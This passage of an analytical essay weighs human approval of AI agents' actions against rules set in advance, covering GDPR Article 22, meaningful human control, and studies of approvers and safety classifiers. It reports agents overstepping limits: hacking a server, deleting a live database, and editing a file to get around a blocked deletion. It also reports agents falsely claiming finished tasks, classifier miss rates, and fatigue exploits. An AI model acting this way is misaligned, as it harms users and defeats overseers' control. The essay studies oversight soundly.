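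### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Loans are a harder case because a bank doesn't have a doctor's duty of care, but its refusal can cost someone a home. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

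The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details and their weighting as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

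The court held that Article 22 still applied to the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score therefore counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might have had no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who have never invoked it. National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* reports that the court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

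Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the bank followed the scores almost every time. If so, adding a person who nearly always agrees with the machine may not take a decision outside Article 22. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also agree nearly every time. A better test, from official guidance that Huq cites, is whether the reviewer considers other factors before making the final decision.

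Suppose a bank manager approves the agent's new lending rule (change E), and the software then refuses applicants without anyone looking at their cases. The manager's approval probably doesn't make those refusals human decisions, because it covered only the rule. If the bank relies on the contract exception, it has to provide human intervention when applicants ask for it, usually after the refusal. Article 22 therefore gives the bank little reason to require approval of the change, and much more reason to have a good appeals process.

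In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", including the protection of dignity. He recommends giving people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions, and involving humans before, after and above the loop as well as in it.

The EU may also weaken the article. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights campaign group EDRi, warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a proposed reform could let a company treat automation as necessary simply because it designed its service that way. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

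### Does a hurried approver show respect?

Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how the system reads hearing transcripts and other evidence and recommends a decision. At least one human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy.

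Five minutes may be enough for a referee to read the claimant's own account of a simple claim, see that the recommendation deals with it properly, and sign. But agreeing takes only a signature, while disagreeing means rewriting the decision and setting off an investigation, so a referee with a long queue has an incentive to agree. Susienka has the same worry about people who supervise AI decisions, and doubts that endorsing the result and signing the paperwork is enough.

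A referee who signs without reading hasn't taken on any of the burden of deciding, so the claimant gets no more respect than they would from a machine. The claimant may even be worse off, because they might not appeal if the signature leads them to believe that a person has considered their case.

If Susienka is right about the gravest decisions, the human who makes one has to know whom it affects, understand what it will do to those people, and be free to decide otherwise. People who approve software changes rarely know whom the changes will affect. The manager who approves the lending rule can at least ask what kinds of people would lose access to loans under it, and whether the bank could give them a good reason.

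Those questions are worthwhile, but they are more like a legislator's than a judge's. A parliament doesn't disrespect taxpayers by setting a tax rate without meeting them, as long as someone will listen if the tax office gets their case wrong. The bank's applicants also need someone with enough time to hear them and the power to reverse a refusal.

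## The case for setting rules in advance instead

A bank can treat applicants decently without having a person approve each decision first, if someone can reverse a refusal on appeal. Some philosophers and engineers would extend this approach to most of what an agent does. The principal would set rules in advance, review the agent's actions afterwards, and change any rules that turned out to be wrong. On this view, approving actions one at a time often gives people much less control than it seems to.

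### Too many actions, each of them reasonable

Baum and colleagues use the example of a secretary agent that works for the leader of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, say 40. If she spends a minute approving each one, she loses 40 minutes of every hour, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she spends five seconds on each, she loses only about three minutes, but she can't learn much about a message in that time, so her approval becomes a formality.

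If a reviewer reads the important items carefully and lets the rest through, someone has to set a rule in advance for which items are important.

The other argument is that some harms show only across many actions. Suppose that in one week the agent declines 12 of 20 meeting requests from students and 8 of 80 from everyone else. It has a good reason each time, such as a full calendar or a minor topic, but it turns students away more often because they tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book further ahead. The group leader might have approved each of the 20 refusals, but would immediately see the problem in a table showing that the agent refused 60% of students and 10% of other people.

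An attentive approver might notice the pattern after the fifth disappointed student. That is less likely if several people share the queue or the refusals are scattered among hundreds of other requests.

### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013 to demand human control over each individual attack, which is close to a demand for approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a different meaning. They started from the view that having a human in the loop is not enough, because someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on may have too little information to control anything, or no influence over the parts of the process that matter morally.

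They set two conditions for control:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change its behaviour. For example, if the university tightens its confidentiality policy, the secretary agent should send out fewer drafts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control, on this account, depends more on whether the machine's behaviour follows the person's reasons than on the causal link between person and machine that engineers usually have in mind.

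A company can't satisfy tracing just by naming someone responsible. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that declaring the safety driver responsible would not be enough. The driver would also need the right training and a system that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

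A careful approver can help meet both conditions by refusing actions that conflict with the principal's reasons and by understanding what the agent is doing. But neither condition explicitly requires approval, and a hurried approver may not help meet either one.

Later work on this account separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues think people who review single actions mostly deal with the close reasons. The group leader's commitment to her students is a distant reason, and the agent can fail to honor it without making a bad decision about any particular meeting.

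### Writing the agenda, inspecting and revising

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write down what they call a *normative agenda*, with four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, it might include the following:

- *Purposes.* Keep correspondence moving, and protect time for supervising students. If the two conflict, students come first.
- *Limits.* The agent may decline meetings, but may not send unpublished work outside the group.
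- *Considerations.* The group leader is a mentor, and collaborators trust her with confidential work. The agent should weigh such commitments when the rules don't settle a case.
- *Conditions for escalation.* The agent should stop and ask her when it is unsure, when a request is of a new kind, when a lot is at stake, or when a pattern is emerging, such as a third refusal to a student in one week.

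Her roles as supervisor, employee and grant recipient already come with duties, so she doesn't have to invent all of this. But she does have to notice where those duties conflict, for instance when a student urgently needs her on the day a funder expects a report.

A human secretary would pick up many of these commitments from colleagues, and she could check in conversation whether the secretary had understood them. She can't rely on either with an agent, so she has to state her reasons. A list of rules alone would not be enough, because the rules have exceptions. For example, she may want the agent to decline unexpected media requests, but not one from an old collaborator who is now writing an article.

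The agent then works within the agenda, and technical controls have to keep it there. These include the agent's training, restrictions built into its software, and outside barriers such as limits on the networks it can reach. If none of these controls makes the agent respond to the agenda, the agenda only records what the group leader would like the agent to do.

Afterwards she compares the agent's record with the agenda. She may learn from the refusals that she cares more about supervision than she had written down. She may find cases where the agenda didn't rank two considerations. Students and collaborators may also object to something she thought was fine. She then revises the agenda and repeats the process. Some checks happen during the working day, while others cover months of work.

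For this to work, she has to be able to read the record and change the agenda without waiting for someone to retrain the agent. Baum and colleagues note that a system fails this test if it produces a million justifications that no human can read, even if they are all correct.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

The worry about a responsibility gap was that nobody answers for harm that nobody could foresee or control. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal does, under what they call *strict moral answerability*. Their argument has three steps:

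1. Roles come with duties to guard against particular harms. A driver has to guard against collisions, and a group leader against neglecting students or leaking confidential work.
2. When she hands part of her work to an agent, she carries out that duty by setting, inspecting and revising the agenda.
3. If a harm of that kind happens anyway, she owes an explanation to the people affected, whether or not she did anything wrong.

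The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the third step. In his view, people are answerable for a harm only if, in the situation itself, they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the agent leaks a draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the group leader had no such opportunity.

Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from an earlier paper by Kiener, one of the co-authors. People can have an opportunity to prevent a harm as it happens, and also an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against the harm. The group leader had the earlier opportunity when she wrote the agenda and each time she revised it, so she has to answer for the leak.

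The word "strict" comes from law, where a person can commit some offences without intention or negligence. But strict answerability doesn't imply blame. The group leader can justify what happened by showing that the agenda was sound and the agent acted properly. She can excuse herself by admitting a fault in the agenda that she could not reasonably have discovered. She can also argue that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. She is open to blame only if she has no good answer. The agent's provider may also have to answer if its software failed to hold the agent to a reasonable agenda, but that doesn't reduce her own duty to answer.

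If this is right, accountability doesn't require anyone to approve each act. Suppose a patient dies after an agent changes the ambulance routing (change C) under rules that the head of the dispatch centre wrote. The head owes the family an answer about that change, even if the head first hears of it from the family.

The argument is fairly convincing about who owes the answer, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. Baum and colleagues hold that a neglected student is entitled to an answer even if the group leader can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The family might therefore get the rules, a log and an apology, but not the explanation that an approver who had studied the routing could give.

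Baum and colleagues also consider only a single human principal. They leave out cases where several people share the oversight or the principal is an institution, and both are true of most companies that use agents.

### Control without watching

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a machine without supervising it while it works. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature, although the thermostat turns the heating on and off by itself. Similarly, soldiers can control a weapon that picks its own targets if they set suitable limits before launching it. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. Wood concludes that human control requires people in the policy loop, but not necessarily in the firing loop.

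One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires. The hardware also limits what the weapon can attack, since one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away.

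Wood thinks Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for too much when they require the system itself to respond to moral reasons. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warm room. If the visitor falls ill, the fault lies with the person who forgot to change the setting, and that person was still in control of the thermostat.

Wood also distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines to which people hand it over. An officer who decides where, when and against what a weapon may operate has made a real decision, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. An analyst who approves whatever targets a computer recommends may not have made one, even though every strike needs the analyst's approval. So a person who approves each action can have less control than one who sets the limits beforehand and is absent when the machine acts.

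This argument depends on users knowing their machine well enough to predict roughly what it will do. Wood also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. A thermostat has very few ways to reach 72°F, whereas an agent told to fix a fault may find a way its principal never considered. The comparison with weapons therefore works better for hard limits than for instructions. Blocking a coding agent's access to the live database is like limiting a weapon's range, but telling the agent to leave the database alone is not, because the agent can still reach it.

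### Amazon, IBM and "accountability end to end"

Some large technology companies have reached similar conclusions for practical reasons. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that having a human in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard, because people who approve actions repeatedly soon do it badly. He proposed "accountability end to end" instead, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. A human owner stays responsible for the work from start to finish, even when nobody approves the individual steps, so whoever deployed the agent has to answer for it if one of its scripts brings down a service.

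Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so logs distinguish what an agent did on a person's behalf from what that person did. It also sets three layers of limits. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web adds that none of this is foolproof.

Brandwine has seen agents fixate on a destructive plan, such as upgrading a database by deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt the live service works much better. This supports including reasons as well as rules in an agenda. It also suggests that instructions are a poor substitute for limits that the agent can't get around.

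According to The Next Web, IBM has called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop instead amounts to "liability laundering". The phrase presumably means that the reviewer serves as the company's moral crumple zone. *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, an article published by IBM (Slocum, 2026), lists questions that a company should be able to answer about an agent's work, including who authorised the whole transaction, what the agent was set up to do, whether it did only that, and whether it lost its access afterwards. The company should also know which humans own the process and, "if required", which consented while the agent was running, so approval is an optional part of a longer record.

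Amazon and IBM sell products for companies that use agents, so they have a commercial interest in oversight that doesn't slow agents down. Amazon also still uses some human approval. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after an outage, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

End-to-end accountability could also shift the blame to another convenient person, such as an engineer who deployed the agent on a manager's orders. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware offers a better principle in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Another executive in the article adds that the owner needs the authority to change or suspend the agent's work. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes a similar change in law, shifting liability from the humans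 in the loop to those outside it, because a human in the loop can't overcome poor design.

Courts and legislators are already willing to hold companies liable without asking who approved what. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. In October two US senators announced a bill under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into other systems. But *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) notes that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

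### Cases that no rule foresaw

One objection to setting rules in advance is that nobody can write rules for everything. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a Singapore discussion paper of May 2026. A woman tells her AI agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its record shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

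Baum and colleagues accept that the rules will be incomplete and want the agent to ask its principal in unfamiliar situations. But this agent recognised that it should ask and went ahead anyway, so better wording might not have stopped it. Software that held every action until the woman approved it could have prevented the leak, and she would only have missed a class.

Kozlovski raises a further problem, which better foresight can't solve. Sometimes the relevant reasons don't favour one option over another. The student's emergency and the funder's deadline may each have a strong claim on the group leader's afternoon, with no fact about which is stronger. Neither the agent nor the group leader can then find a right answer, but she can make a choice and stand by it. That is a good reason for the agent to ask her, at least when the choice matters, though it first has to recognise that the reasons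 don't settle it.

### Inspection can become theatre

People who approve requests without reading them can also inspect logs without reading them. Baum and colleagues accept that a company could collect agendas, inspection records and revisions that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They think their requirements make this easier to recognise, but don't claim to prevent it. They also admit that inspection takes a lot of time and that a principal without support will fail at it.

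Even honest inspection can miss a lot. Suppose the secretary agent handles 1,600 messages in a week and leaks confidential work in four of them. If the group leader reads 80 messages at random, she has only about a 19% chance of seeing any of the leaks. She would do much better to search for every attachment the agent sent outside the group. But she has to know what to look for, and the worst failures may be of a kind she hasn't thought of.

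The record itself may be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. So inspectors, like approvers, need some evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

### Answering afterwards does not undo the harm

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched an unrelated file for an access token that would allow the deletion. Thirty hours later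 the founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account of the failure while still working to restore service to customers.

Crane answered for the deletion promptly and in public, but his customers still needed their data. Strict answerability establishes who must explain a loss and may encourage principals to be careful, but it can't undo the loss.

Defenders of advance rules can reply that prevention depends on limits the principal sets before the agent starts. An agent can't delete live data if it has no access to a token that allows it to. But Crane presumably never meant the agent to have that token, so the principal has to know what the agent can reach as well as what it has permission to use.

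Baum and colleagues are stricter about this than Amazon. They judge that agents in use don't yet meet their requirements, and conclude that companies should put off high-risk uses until agents do. Newer agents may be more reliable than those in the study they cite. Still, their argument doesn't support dropping approval today and relying on limits that a company knows don't always hold.

### Escalation brings some approval back

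The secretary agent's rules include an approval gate, because the agent stops and waits for the group leader to decide when it meets a condition for escalation. Baum and colleagues say that advance rules complement human intervention and determine when it happens. Their disagreement with defenders of approval is therefore mostly about which actions should wait for approval.

Setting rules in advance leaves the approver far fewer items to review. At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 320 in an eight-hour day. If 2% of them meet a condition for escalation, the group leader gets about six requests a day and can spend several minutes on each. However, she won't see the other 314 before the agent acts, so a badly chosen condition can cause harm until an inspection reveals it.

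Some conditions are also easier to enforce. Software outside the agent can hold any message with an unpublished manuscript attached, or any command that deletes a storage volume. A condition such as "ask when you are unsure" relies on the agent's judgement, which failed in the midnight example. The group leader can safely let the agent decline most meetings if she reviews the pattern of refusals on Friday, when she can still offer the students another time. She should approve the manuscripts before they go out, because by Friday the recipients will have read them.

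## Whether human approvers catch harmful actions

An agent that stops six times a day for approval is safer only if the approver refuses when something is wrong. In the cost–benefit rule, *d* is the chance that an approver blocks a harmful action. The examples used guesses such as 30% and 90%, but researchers have measured *d* directly, mostly in artificial settings.

### One dangerous command per session

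In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, so that a classifier, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session in a test environment, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

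They blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

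The testers had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than normal. The study used clearly dangerous commands, which probably favors a classifier designed to look for them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Where users had approved actions themselves, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. With the classifier, the figure was 2.4%. But users chose which mode to work in, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also doesn't account for how often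 each kind of session gets flagged.

### Approving commands and approving plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect approver who cared only about harm would approve 99.9% of requests.

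The 39% rejection rate for *plans* Claude presents for approval is more revealing. Users may reject a plan simply because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous, but the rate shows that they will say no when they understand a request and have an opinion about it. A plan also comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A request to run a command interrupts the job, and refusing it delays something the user wants finished.

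Approving plans can't simply replace approving commands, because an agent can carry out a good plan with a bad command, as in the tax rounding example. A company could have a person approve the plan and a machine check that each command stays within it. The machine would then have to determine what the person agreed to, which Anthropic's classifier has had trouble doing.

### What the classifier misses

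In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the auto mode classifier missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic took some of the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them, so human approvers had caught at least a few. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

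Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the system on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling an old computing job, and ran them in environments where the user's own jobs and files were next to similar ones that the user had no right to touch. Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. The system let through 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions.

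The classifier never examined edits to files inside the project, because users can normally review those later, so it missed some unauthorised actions. For example, when Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

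Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also ran their test before Anthropic improved the classifier. In a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, for example, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 89% therefore applies to obvious dangers, and a company whose agents mostly get vague instructions about shared systems should expect a lower rate. It shouldn't assume that people would do better on those tasks, since Ji and colleagues didn't test any people.

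### Reviewers who approve more over time

Someone reviewing a finished change has more to look at, and usually more time, than someone approving a single command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects. They made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

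Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons should still have inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But better code could produce similar figures. The agents received updates during 2025, and if they made fewer mistakes, a careful reviewer would approve more changes and find less to comment on. Reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people, which rules out a general drop in standards but not an improvement in the agents.

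One result suggests that better code doesn't fully explain the extra approvals. Better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike, but a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. Experienced reviewers may still have received better code because they had learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't say how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

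### How much is fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the usual explanation for careless approval, and Brandwine gave it as a reason for Amazon to rely less on human approvers. In Anthropic's experiment, it could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% near the start to 5% later. It doesn't explain why they caught so few near the start, unless they arrived with the habit of approving without checking.

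Whether approvers catch harmful actions matters for proposals to send them fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants to send human reviewers only the uncertain or higher-impact actions. The model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports this, but it assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In one version, where reviewers start to tire after 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions get through if reviewers check every action, compared with 42% if they check only about two thirds. Raising the share of dangerous commands that approvers block from 5% to 17% would be a larger relative improvement, but they would still miss five out of six.

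In the same model, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

Two surveys from late 2026 suggest that many developers bring the habit with them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if they notice which requests are of that kind. One developer complained about having to click something every ten seconds.

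Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% do, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspect the exact lines an agent changed did report paying closer attention to destructive commands.

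Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less close review than others for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. These are self-reports from volunteers, and some of the actions may have been safe to approve without close review. Still, the results don't suggest that approvers take more care when lives are at stake.

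Some users avoid approval requests altogether, so a company that asks too often may end up with no human approval at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### What the approver can see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of file damage, leaks and related security flaws involving coding agents. A failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request didn't show what the command would really do. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Among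 harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully recover from.

People publish reports about disasters but seldom about requests they sensibly refused, so the reports can't show how often approvers catch harmful actions. They do show why a conscientious approver might miss one.

An experiment supports this explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

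*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most encouraging figure for human approvers. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each request on average.

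So people can do much better than 13.6% without taking long. The requests described each action in plain language, including who would receive a message or how much something cost. But more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay alert, and they had no work of their own to finish. Some of the seven were also more presumptuous than harmful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost 90% of participants allowed.

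Yan also asked some participants to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules still relied on approval, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Every attempt to read private data was outside the task, so "never" would have stopped all of them without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

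Approvers might also do better if they could see a command's results before they became permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user judges a list of changed files once, instead of guessing what dozens of commands will do. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents themselves noticed and reversed it. In the other 3, the damage stayed in the temporary area, where a user could still reject it. Rejecting changes can't undo the leak of a password, so the system asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

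### What 13.6% means for the cost–benefit rule

Suppose, as in the earlier database example, that one change in a thousand is harmful and that approval costs about $60 per change ($50 for the review and about $10 for good changes refused by mistake). Suppose also that the approver blocks 13.6% of harmful changes.

If a harmful change costs $2,000,000, the approver prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.136 × $2,000,000 = $272 per change. That is well above the $60 cost of approval, so approval is better than no approval. But the company still loses about $1,290 per change, so it would do better to forbid the changes. If rollback reduces the loss to $200,000, the approver prevents an average loss of only $27 per change, which is less than approval costs.

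This approver is the best option only if a harmful change costs between about $440,000 and $510,000. Below that range, the company should let the agent go ahead without approval, and above it, the company should forbid the changes.

If the classifier screens changes before the approver does, it stops 89% of the harmful ones, which reduces the expected loss in the $2,000,000 case from $2,000 to $220 per change. If the approver's misses are independent of the classifier's, the approver then blocks 13.6% of the remaining harmful changes and saves about $30 per change, half of what approval costs.

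The classifier's mistakes and the testers' mistakes don't seem to be independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 harmful commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of them (5.2%). At that rate, the approver saves about $11. The table shows the average value of a change, assuming that the classifier costs ten cents per check and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good changes.

| Check | Harmful change costs $2,000,000 | Harmful change costs $200,000 |
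|---|---|---|
| None | −$1,500 | +$300 |
| Approver | −$1,290 | +$270 |
| Classifier | +$280 | +$480 |
| Both | +$230 | +$420 |

The $50 in this calculation should buy a proper review, but the testers were clicking through requests. Ten seconds of a developer's time costs perhaps 20 cents. At that price, approval costs about $10 per change, mostly from mistaken refusals. An approver who clicks through requests is then worth having without a classifier, even in the $200,000 case, and roughly breaks even behind a classifier in the $2,000,000 case. The table therefore counts against expensive reviews only if they catch no more harmful actions than quick ones, which Anthropic's experiment didn't test.

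The answer also depends on the classifier doing as well as it did on obvious dangers. If it missed 81% of harmful changes, as it did on ambiguous requests, the remaining expected loss would be $1,620 per change. An approver who caught 13.6% of the missed changes would prevent about $220 of that loss, so even a $50 review would be worthwhile.

### Which arguments for approval survive

The evidence most weakens the argument that people should approve each command because they will catch the harmful ones. Where a good classifier is available, quick human approval adds little protection against obvious dangers. The evidence is less damaging to the case for approvers who have time, can see what an action will do, and know something the agent doesn't, because none of these experiments tested such approvers. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure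 themselves.

Risk to life is a reason for a higher standard of checking, and an approver who catches one dangerous command in seven doesn't meet it. A hospital that relied on such an approver would give its patients less protection than it could.

Accountability partly survives, because a classifier can't answer to anyone, but it needs approvers who read the requests.

These figures do less to weaken the argument from authority. Someone has to decide what the agent may do, even if they are bad at spotting dangerous commands, and the classifier's mistakes about consent show that a machine can't always infer that decision. However, a principal who approves requests without reading them has hardly made a decision. The studies also do little to weaken the case for respect, since none of them looked at decisions such as prison sentences or loans.

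### A trial that would settle more

The most useful missing figure is how often approvers catch harmful actions during their normal work, when such actions are rare. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request that does nothing if someone approves it. The approvers should agree to this beforehand and know that tests will happen, but not when.

Suppose 200 developers each see 50 requests a day, and one request in 500 is a test. That makes 20 tests a day, or 400 in four working weeks, with about two for each developer. The company could randomly divide the developers into four groups:

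- one that sees the usual commands
- one that sees a plain description of each action's effects
- one that sees the same descriptions but has to wait a minute before approving
- one that sees only requests a classifier has marked as uncertain, plus the tests

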